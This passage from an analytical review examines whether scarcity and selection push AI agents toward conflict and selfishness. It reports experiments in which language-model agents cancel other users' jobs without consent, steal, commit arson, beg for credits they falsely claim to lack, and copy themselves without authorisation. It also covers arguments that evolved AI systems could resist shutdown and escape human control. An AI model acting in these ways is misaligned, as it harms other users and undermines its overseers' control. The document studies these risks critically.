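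Vallinder and Hughes allowed a direct attack in a second version of the donor game, where a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. They intended this as punishment for selfish agents, but because only the richer half survived, it could also help an agent overtake a close rival. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent of encounters, and their populations became much poorer. Claude agents used it in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, and their populations became richer on average. These averages don't show whether the agents that attacked were more likely to survive.

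*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates how moral dispositions evolve among language-model agents that can kill one another. Selfish agents did worst in every setting. When resources were scarce, a few of them attacked other selfish agents pre-emptively, which further reduced the number of selfish agents. Killing was rare, so the result is weak evidence about how scarcity affects violence.

A more direct test would let agents in the arithmetic market take money from one another. Theft could spread only if some prompt encouraged it, and the model that rewrites the prompts might rarely write such a prompt or might refuse to. The experiment would therefore need to record which prompts the model writes and which survive.

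## Language-model agents sharing scarce resources

When agents in an evolving population hurt one another, either selection or scarcity could be responsible. Experiments that impose scarcity without inheritance help separate the two. Unsuccessful agents in these experiments may die, but copies of successful ones don't replace them, so any conflict must come from how the models respond to their situation.

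Such simulations are older than language models. In Sugarscape (1996), simple rule-following agents foraged on a grid. GovSim (2024) tested whether language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it.

Agents can harm one another in a shortage without attacking. For example, they may all crowd onto the same machine because none knows what the others will do. They can also attack for reasons unrelated to the shortage, such as because the setting resembles a story in which characters fight.

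### Crowding

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied crowding in a game where agents couldn't attack each other. In each round, seven agents decided whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them. C ranged from 1 to 6, and the agents didn't know its value. If C or fewer tried, those who tried gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

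The agents ran six small models with 124 to 410 million weights (two agents shared one model). Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Code outside the model turned this prediction into m, the forecast chance that there would be enough room. The agent then tried with probability

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with a p of 1 follows the forecast, and one with a p of 0 does the opposite. The dispositions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, and learning consisted of small changes to p.

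Johnson compared these diverse, learning agents with a baseline in which each agent tried to use the resource with probability C/7. The learning agents overloaded the resource more often than the baseline when C was below 4, and less often when C was 4 or more.

Johnson's explanation is that agents with similar dispositions move together, which makes demand swing widely. A group of k agents that always act alike adds k² to the variance of demand, so a group of seven adds 49. In the most elaborate version of the game, outside code sorted agents with similar dispositions into groups. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which add only 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Grouping therefore helped when the resource was scarce, but it did harm when capacity was ample, because demand still swung more than it would have without groups. In a population of 15, grouping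 lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 6 and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 10.

The formula suggests a simpler reason for the main result. If the dispositions average one half and the agents make the same forecast, the average chance of trying is also one half, whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. About 3.5 of the seven agents then try in each round, which is too many for a small resource and comfortably few for a large one. The table gives the overload rates for independent agents that try at either rate:

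| Capacity | Each tries with chance C/7 | Each tries with chance one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Tossing a fair coin does worse than the baseline at a capacity of 3 and better at 4, which is also where Johnson's learning agents overtook the baseline. At a capacity of 1, the coin gives 94 percent, close to the 91.5 percent Johnson measured for agents in groups. Much of the effect may therefore come from agents not matching their demand to the capacity, rather than from their intelligence. The baseline agents had the right rate built in. Identical agents that learned did worst of all under scarcity, so being simple and identical does not make devices safe.

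Johnson also found that some individuals did very well while the system failed. When there was room for only one agent, agents that followed the forecast won 84 percent of rounds, which Johnson likens to the tribal dominance in *Lord of the Flies*. But in an overloaded round, the agents that stay away win. Agents that tried to use the resource could win at most 8.5 percent of rounds, so the followers won mainly by holding back, which took nothing from other agents.

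Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Johnson reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related failure in newer models. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs with shared capacity, and groups running the model Sol completed 6.0 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, and fell to 5.1 when all nine prompts contained the same number. The overall share of requests for the most popular option was nearly the same in both cases, so different numbers seem to have helped by making agents in the same group choose differently.

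The tendency of copies to act alike can favour restraint in a contest between two of them, but here it makes them collide.

### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents on more ordinary work. Several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide, and either each user had their own agent or one coordinator served them all. The separate agents could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens for running AI jobs. In another, four programmers needed to get code changes tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients could get appointments at a fully booked clinic only if other patients' appointments were moved.

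The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved or, for the clinic, how often it booked the urgent patient in time and also rebooked the patient who had been moved:

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
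| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The coordinator faced the same shortage as the separate agents, so the shortage alone can't explain the gap. Many agents did nothing, which explains part of it. As teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent.

Messages also arrived too late. In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders for food or lodging, and one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 percent of the failed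 Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46 percent when rerun without it.

These failures are miscoordination, but some agents also interfered with others directly. Agents sharing the token budget could cancel or shrink one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. An agent that cancels a rival's job to make room for its own user's job is in conflict with that rival, not just competing with it.

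Yet runs with such takeovers usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without them. The budget could not cover every job, so stopping a less important one could help the group even though it hurt the job's owner. Whether a takeover counts as an attack or as rough management depends on which job it made room for, so counting takeovers isn't enough to tell which it was. A Claude model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.

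Instructions reduced miscoordination. Opus 5's success rose from 71 to 95 percent when the clinic agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams that shared the token budget, whatever their size. An agent that benefits from cancelling a rival's jobs may ignore such advice. Preventing agents from cancelling other agents' jobs is more reliable, but it would also prevent useful cancellations.

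### Attacks under survival pressure

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the severity of the shortage directly. Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a grid of 81 squares with eight sources of food. They could gather, move, trade, rest, train or attack an agent on the same square. Every turn cost each agent a fixed amount of food, and an agent with none left died. Pasichnyk raised this cost while keeping the food supply the same:

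| Food cost per turn | Attacks | Trades | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 11 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

The number of attacks falls as food gets scarcer, but mainly because agents die sooner and have fewer chances to attack. At a cost of 7, the agents took 201 actions, about 9 percent of which were attacks. At a cost of 2, they took 648, of which 12 or 13 percent were attacks, depending on which of the two runs that total belongs to. Pasichnyk puts the share at 9 to 14 percent under moderate pressure. Harsher scarcity therefore didn't make these agents noticeably more aggressive. But the experiment never tested real plenty, since at least 12 of the 16 agents died even at the lowest cost.

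Pasichnyk's main claim is that cooperation peaks at intermediate pressure, as human performance is said to do under moderate stress. The peak depends on a single run with 29 trades, and only the lowest cost has two runs, so one lucky series of trades could produce the same pattern.

In another run, agents competed for mates instead of struggling to survive. Eight "providers" could propose reproduction to eight "choosers", and reproducing used up food and tokens, the simulation's second currency, from both. Each agent also consumed 2 units of food per turn to stay alive. In 40 turns the agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had three offspring and never attacked. Pasichnyk suggests that attacking a potential mate would have been counterproductive.

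Selection can't have removed the aggression. The offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' attributes, with mutations, but three births are far too few to change a population, and the same language model made every agent's decisions. The model must have responded differently to the new situation. Death was still a danger, and 7 of the 19 agents died. But the grid was smaller, the game was shorter and the agents could now send messages, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The experiment is worth repeating with one change at a time.

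Agents built on other models may attack much more often. Pasichnyk cites an earlier foraging experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked at rates above 80 percent when resources were scarce.

### Emergence World

The most elaborate of these simulations comes from Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories, a town hall where they could vote and more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, theft and arson. They lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. To recharge, they needed credits, which they could earn by winning grants in peer votes, receive as gifts or steal.

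Every town had the same rules, including bans on theft and violence. Only the models differed. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's shorter account from May 2026, gives these crime counts:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
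| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The Gemini agents committed the most crimes, and all of them survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but all of them died because they didn't do what was needed to get energy. Agents could die only by running out of energy or being voted out, so punches could not kill, but a theft could contribute to a death by taking the credits an agent needed to recharge.

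Most of the crimes didn't gain anyone credits either. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town rather than 352: 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 assaults. Theft was more common in the Grok town, where it accounted for 71 of the 183 crimes, according to Avaz's Bosnian news report *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*.

Counting crimes also misses theft by deceit. Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but there were 18 cases, confirmed from credit records, in which an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none while it still had some. No other town had as many. The comparison is rough because the Grok agents had only four days to do the same.

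Agents seemed to behave differently when they lived with other models. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions when living only with one another, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Emergence AI argues that Claude agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours, but the evidence is weak. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, of which three were crimes, all committed by the same agent.

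The company ran a second experiment over the summer and published it in September 2026. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the experiment used eight towns and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The simulation permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero energy for 24 hours. The researchers also staged three disturbances: a phishing campaign, a false notice that human lawmakers planned to shut the towns down, and a tool for reading other agents' private diaries.

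Agents stole from one another and set fire to a building. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that, in one case, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. The Grok town again ended on the fourth day. Its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, according to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. Because the researchers had planted false messages, later misbehaviour in the surviving towns can't be attributed to scarcity alone.

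Both experiments are demonstrations by a vendor. Emergence AI ran each of the first five towns several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, but its figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say the results don't support rankings of models or claims about causes. The energy rules were the same in every town, so the experiments show how differently models behave under one set of conditions but not how a worse shortage would affect their behavior.

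Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation doesn't fit the first Grok town well, because its agents committed 183 crimes in about four days.

### Are the agents playing a part?

Language models learn from human writing, including stories and games about survival. A model placed in a town with rivals, dwindling energy and a tool for punching may act as characters in such stories usually do. If so, its violence is little evidence of what it would do while managing a company's servers. In *The World that deleted itself*, the commentator reamby similarly argues that a company designed the setting of Emergence World, so the outcomes can't be interpreted as if the setting were neutral.

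The prompts from the first Emergence World experiment support the objection. They warned agents "YOU WILL DIE" if their energy reached zero. They described the theft tool and how to use it, but said that theft was illegal and risky. They also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of four needs each agent had to maintain, but said that violence was a crime. Several roles also encouraged misconduct. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could.

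But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts led to no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town. The agents didn't simply act out their roles either. In the mixed town, the conflict mediator committed three crimes, and the intel specialist committed nine, only one of which was a theft. A resource strategist and a behaviour analyst committed 216 between them. Of these four agents, all but the intel specialist ran on Gemini.

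Pasichnyk's prompts contained no advice on strategy, which removed one source of role-play, but they listed attack as one of a handful of actions in a recognisable survival game.

The unapproved takeovers of jobs in *Worse Together* are harder to dismiss as role-play. The agents were doing routine office work, and their users described deadlines and the consequences of missing them, not a fight for survival. Some models still repeatedly cancelled other people's jobs. These cancellations are weaker evidence of hostility than a physical attack would be, but better evidence of what agents might do when they share a real computing budget.

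Role-play doesn't make an action harmless, since an agent that deletes a competitor's files because it is playing a ruthless character has still deleted them. But role-play does matter for prediction, because behaviour that depends on a dramatic setting may not appear in a dull one. Researchers could test this by keeping the tools, rewards and shortage the same and changing only the story, for example from "stealing energy from a neighbour" to "reassigning another user's processor time". If attacks disappeared under the second description, the story was causing them. To find out whether scarcity also plays a part, researchers would need to vary the supply under both descriptions, with enough runs to distinguish a trend from chance.

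## Rival programs and scarce compute outside the laboratory

Malware, software that misuses other people's computers, has been deleting rival malware for more than twenty years. No experimenter set the rules of these contests, and the programs were far too simple to be imitating stories about survival. But people wrote them, so the attacks may be better evidence about the programmers than about how programs behave under selection.

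### Worms that deleted other worms

In early 2004 three families of email worm, Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom, were spreading at the same time. In four days around the start of March, antivirus companies spotted six new variants of Bagle and two of Netsky, according to Mail & Guardian's *A nest of worms on the internet* (2004). One of the Netsky variants tried to remove Bagle.C from the computers it infected. Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense said it looked like a "turf war" over infected computers. Netsky.D tried to remove MyDoom and another worm, Mimail. eWeek's *Latest Worm Infestation Puts Security Firms on Alert* suggested that removing them might help Netsky.D work better.

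The worm writers also insulted each other in their code. ESJ's *Worm Writers One-Up Each Other* (2004) quotes a line from Bagle.I: "don't ruine our bussiness, wanna start a war ?" Morgenstern's *Virus Writers Start Dissing Match with New Worms* (2004) reports that the security company F-Secure also found messages to Netsky's author in Bagle.J and MyDoom.G.

The worms may not have been short of any resource. Sending email takes little processor time, so two worms could probably have shared a computer. The word "bussiness" suggests that Bagle's author made money from infected machines and lost income when Netsky removed Bagle. But pride may explain the feud as much as money does. SC Media's *The biggest worms in the world* describes worm writers trying to outdo each other, which quickly drove up the number of variants. The most prolific single worm in that article, Zafi.b, belonged to none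 of the three families, so a worm could spread widely without being part of the feud.

### Mining programs and processor time

Cryptocurrency mining provides a much clearer motive. A mining program makes money by doing calculations, so it makes more when it gets more processor time. Criminals install miners on other people's computers, where somebody else's miner may already be running. *The Crypto Miners Fight For CPU Cycles* (Mertens, 2018) describes a program that installed a miner and looked for other miners to shut down, along with security tools and anything else using a lot of processor time.

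Security companies have found many versions of this. F5's *CryptoSink Campaign Deploys a New Miner Malware* describes processor time on infected machines as the most critical factor in what the company calls the "botnet crypto-wars" (a botnet is a network of infected computers under one operator's control). Trend Micro's *Linux Coin Miner Copied Scripts From KORKERDS* (2019) describes a miner that reused part of a rival's code. It removed that rival and other malware on a scale the company had never seen on Linux. Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* describes another miner that spread like a worm and killed off competitors of any malware family.

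Such a routine is worth more when rivals are more common. Suppose a miner earns one unit a day on a computer it has to itself and half a unit on one it shares with a rival. If a proportion q of the infected computers hold a rival, the miner earns an average of 1 − q/2 per computer. A routine that always removes the rival raises this to 1, an increase of about 5 percent if one computer in ten holds a rival and 67 percent if eight in ten do. This ignores the chance that the rival's routine runs first, but attacking adds little to that risk, because a deleted miner can't retaliate and the attacker's copies on other computers are safe. In the terms of the Hawk-Dove game, V is large and C is close to zero, so the theory predicts that every miner will attack.

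The miners fit that prediction, but people designed them that way. Trend Micro, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Crypto-hackers have to play 'capture-the-flag in the cloud' to exploit victims' servers*, says the battle for servers drives the "evolution" of the criminal groups' tools, which get better at removing competitors and resisting removal. Evolution here means that people study their rivals and rewrite their programs, as the players of Darwin and Core War did. Several groups independently writing the same kind of routine is good evidence that attacking rivals is useful where processor time is limited, but not that such a routine would arise if nobody wrote it.

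Selection may still have had some effect. Copies of a worm inherit its removal routine, so if worms with the routine spread further, the routine would become more common even if no other author adopted it. To distinguish this effect from planning by worm authors, someone would need to compare the spread of variants that differed only in whether they had the routine.

Broad historical patterns can't show whether malware evolves. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) likens 25 years of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions change. It attributes the changes to outside disturbances, competition between malware and the response of antivirus software. But succession doesn't require any species to evolve. Malware can be replaced by new kinds that people write, just as a meadow can turn into a forest when seeds blow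 in from elsewhere.

### Viruses that changed by accident

The best evidence of unplanned change comes from the macro viruses of the 1990s. A macro is a small program stored in a document, and these viruses spread when people opened or saved infected files in programs such as Microsoft Word.

Macros survive copying errors much better than ordinary machine code. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the antivirus researcher Dave Chess compares machine code to an eggshell, which breaks if pushed hard, and macros to clay, which deforms but keeps its basic shape. Macro viruses often contained comments, spare copies of their spreading code, and long sections that rarely ran. The NPAD virus had more than 70 variants, nearly all caused by corruption. About half of its 100 lines were rarely used, so many errors did not harm its ability to spread.

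Other errors produced far more variants. According to Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, a fault in Word created thousands of macro virus variants by randomly corrupting them. Word often skipped the damaged lines because the virus writers had included instructions to continue after an error. A variant could spread as long as the one command that copied it was intact.

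Viruses also exchanged macros. Word copied macros by name, so if two viruses on the same computer each had a macro called FileSave, one might copy the other's. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, calls this mating. Some viruses also copied a macro that Microsoft had released to fight an earlier virus.

Some macro viruses lost parts. The Rapi virus had a bug that made it leave some macros behind when a user saved a document in a certain way. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* lists seven macros in a document infected with the original virus. An intermediate form soon gave way to a third form with only three macros, which could still spread and lost no more macros. All three forms kept a large macro that had no part in copying and was easily corrupted, as the theory of deterioration predicts for a function that selection doesn't maintain.

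Antivirus programs could create new viruses by mistake. Bontchev describes a computer infected first with a virus called Concept and then with one called DZT, which overwrote one of Concept's macros. An antivirus program that recognized only Concept would delete the macros with Concept's names, including the one that now belonged to DZT. The remaining DZT macro could spread on its own and counted as a new virus.

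Variation and heredity were therefore present, but there is less evidence of selection. Chess gives a hypothetical example of a virus that displays a silly message every March, which leads people to notice and remove it. If a harmless macro with the same name happened to replace the one that displays the message, the new strain would probably last longer. Iliopoulos and colleagues report a real case in which a random error changed a nonessential part of CIH, a Windows virus. Most scanners no longer detected the variant, which still copied itself and so passed on this advantage. For this to count as selection, the variant would also have had to become more common because scanners missed it.

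Sustained evolution requires a series of improvements, not just one lucky error. Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that self-evolving malware did not yet exist, and that as far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007. Many of those programs changed their appearance to avoid detection but behaved like their ancestors. Evolution works best when 10 to 40 percent of mutations are harmless, but ordinary processor code tolerates changes in only a fraction of a percent of its instructions. Chess likewise expected deliberately written viruses to matter more than accidental ones, even among macro viruses.

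Iliopoulos and colleagues nevertheless thought evolving malware was more feasible than most people assumed, if it varied by incorporating working pieces of code rather than through random errors. Language models that can rewrite programs reduce the obstacle further.

### How scarce computing is

For AI agents, the equivalent of the miners' processor time is time on specialised chips and the electricity to run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

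Computing can still become scarcer if demand grows faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at constant prices was growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year instead, demand would still roughly double relative to it.

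But the starting point is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated supply at the end of 2025 at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text each request contained. That estimate covered only chips that made up about 40 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, so there could have been anything from a severe shortage to a large surplus.

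The evidence is firmer that data centres face shortages of grid capacity and components. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. The agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect all of them to be built. Shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are also slowing construction.

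The difficulty is getting enough electricity to particular places quickly, not a worldwide shortage. In the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an earlier projection of 950 terawatt-hours for data centers in 2030 came to only about 3 percent of global demand. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* notes that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants. The energy used per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year, but the IEA adds that agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

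Hintze writes that the competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun, citing Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, a July 2026 article by Jeroen Kusters and three colleagues. The article reports that the cost of server memory roughly doubled in the first three months of 2026, and that new factories won't add much supply until 2029 or 2030. Manufacturers are moving production from ordinary memory to the kinds AI data centres use, so buyers of phones and personal computers are likely to pay more too. Three companies control 95 percent of the global supply, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Cloud companies, device makers and their customers are competing for a scarce resource, but this is not evidence that AI systems are competing with one another.

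### Who pays for an agent

A company's compute shortage doesn't necessarily become a shortage for its agents. Employers usually pay for the tokens that agents use at work, and can limit them. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. An agent that reaches such a limit stops, but the engineer can restart it the next day. The model's weights remain stored, so running out of tokens doesn't affect how many copies of the model are made. Agents also don't have to earn the right to run. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. That growth depends on what the researchers choose to run.

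Scarcity can still affect which models people choose. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Buyers would then act as the breeders in the breeder scenario, favouring models that do a job with less computing. Accuracy could suffer, as it did in the market that charged agents for tokens, though real customers will notice some errors and switch to another model.

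None of this rewards an agent for harming other agents. Conflict is more likely when agents working for different users share one limited budget, as in the office experiment where some agents cancelled other users' jobs. Even there, an agent that gets more of the budget leaves more copies only if somebody decides to copy it.

Scarcity would select directly among agents only if failing to earn shut an agent down and a surplus paid for copies that inherited whatever had made it profitable. Stealing money could then spread in the same way as answering questions well. Giving an agent a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet isn't enough to create these conditions. If its owner tops up the account whenever the balance runs low, the agent's survival depends on the owner's willingness to keep adding money, and if the owner takes the profits, the agent's success doesn't produce more copies of it.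 How close a self-funding agent comes to meeting the conditions depends on who can refill its account, who can switch it off and what happens to the surplus.

Such an agent would also need a way to copy itself. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already done this in tests, in some cases without explicit instructions or without authorisation. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but that it could allow AI systems to start spreading without humans choosing it.

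Any copies would still need computers to run on. A cryptocurrency miner can use almost any computer, but a large language model needs a lot of computing power. Hintze therefore expects the covert spread of a current model to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that. A chip shortage would make stolen computing time more valuable, but it would also give chip owners more reason to check who is using their chips.

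## Does selection make AI systems selfish?

AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but nobody has yet observed them evolving without human supervision, so predictions about what such evolution would produce still rest on argument. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish, and that people could lose control of them.

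Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish motive. A liver fluke is selfish when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish too, so a bookkeeping program could be selfish even if it deceives nobody and its owner can switch it off at any time. But Hendrycks mostly warns about deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, and evidence that AI systems replace workers doesn't show that those traits are spreading.

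### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers copy weights, reuse training data or have new systems imitate old ones. Critics of the argument mostly accept both claims.

Hendrycks then argues that competition among companies and states selects strongly among these systems. A company that hands decisions to AI saves time and money, so its rivals must do the same or lose business. He argues that developers have already given up some safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then turned out to have abilities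 their developers had not expected. This history is good evidence of strong selection for performance, but not of growing selfishness, since AlphaZero is no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

The most disputed premise is that selfish traits spread better. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will generally earn more. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy. Both examples assume that owners and courts don't punish such behaviour enough to cancel the advantage.

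Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to this:

change in average trait = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + D

Here z is the trait, such as how often an agent lies, f is the number of copies an agent leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if agents that lie more leave more copies. D is the average difference between the new versions and the versions they came from.

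Suppose half the agents in a population lie in 10 percent of conversations and the other half in 30 percent, and the less honest half leave 20 percent more copies. Selection raises the average from 20 to 20.9 percent. If developers also retrain every new version to lie one twentieth less often, the average falls to 19.9 percent. The Price equation applies equally to traits that spread and traits that disappear, so it can't show by itself that selfishness will spread. Predicting that requires measuring the covariance between selfishness and the number of copies an agent leaves, as well as the effect of retraining.

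### Conflict with whom?

Hendrycks draws two conclusions that need separate evidence. One is that unchecked evolution could leave AI systems in perpetual conflict with one another, in arms races like those that gave animals claws and shells. The other is that AI systems would cooperate with one another and exclude people. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer, and advanced AI systems might treat humans the same way.

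Agents could cooperate with some agents while fighting others, as chimpanzees cooperate within a troop and attack other troops. But an agent that deletes its rivals' work may be serving its own user faithfully, and agents that never harm one another could still deceive their users together. The agents in the experiment with deceptive bidders harmed the client, while those in the foraging experiments harmed other agents, so neither result is evidence for the other kind of conflict.

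Hendrycks's argument from kinship is weak. He argues that AI systems are more closely related to one another than to people, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule is measured against the competing population, so two AI systems picked at random from that population have a relatedness of zero, however much they differ from humans. Kin selection could make agents favour others that share a particular heritable tendency, at the expense of other AI systems, but it gives no reason to expect solidarity among AI systems in general. Hendrycks also states the rule backwards: selection favours helping when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness.

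The argument from reciprocity is stronger, because agents that can repay one another have a reason to cooperate. But that reason also applies to people until they have nothing useful to offer. For now, people supply the chips, electricity and money that AI systems depend on.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich dispute the inference from selection to selfishness. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places a population on several scales instead of classifying it as evolving by natural selection or not. The scales include how accurately its members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on these scales are paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection. Human empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have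 no clearly defined offspring.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important scale for AI is how far intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process. In their view, people can direct both which variants appear and which survive, but choosing the survivors matters more. Dog breeders long had no control over mutation, but they bred many dogs for obedience and killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding. This breeding fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced animals that are the opposite of selfish.

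Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he shows that AI development meets the broad definition of natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks wrote that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. They reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will emerge.

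Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated animal can still be dangerous, as some fighting dogs are, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations without human control, both would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

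The two arithmetic markets are good evidence for the main point. They differed only in their payment rules, but accuracy rose in one and collapsed in the other, even though nobody in the second market wanted wrong answers. Breeders also get traits that happen to accompany the ones they choose. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that feral animals descend from tame ones. Feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI systems that escaped human control might likewise start out docile. How long they stayed docile would depend on whether docile systems left as many copies as others, since humans would no longer be selecting for docility.

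### What buyers can see

Competition can make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Investigators examine accidents thoroughly, and an airline with a bad record loses customers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, revelations of security failures contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

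Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear power and aviation. Regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI can fail in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand deep learning systems. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular.

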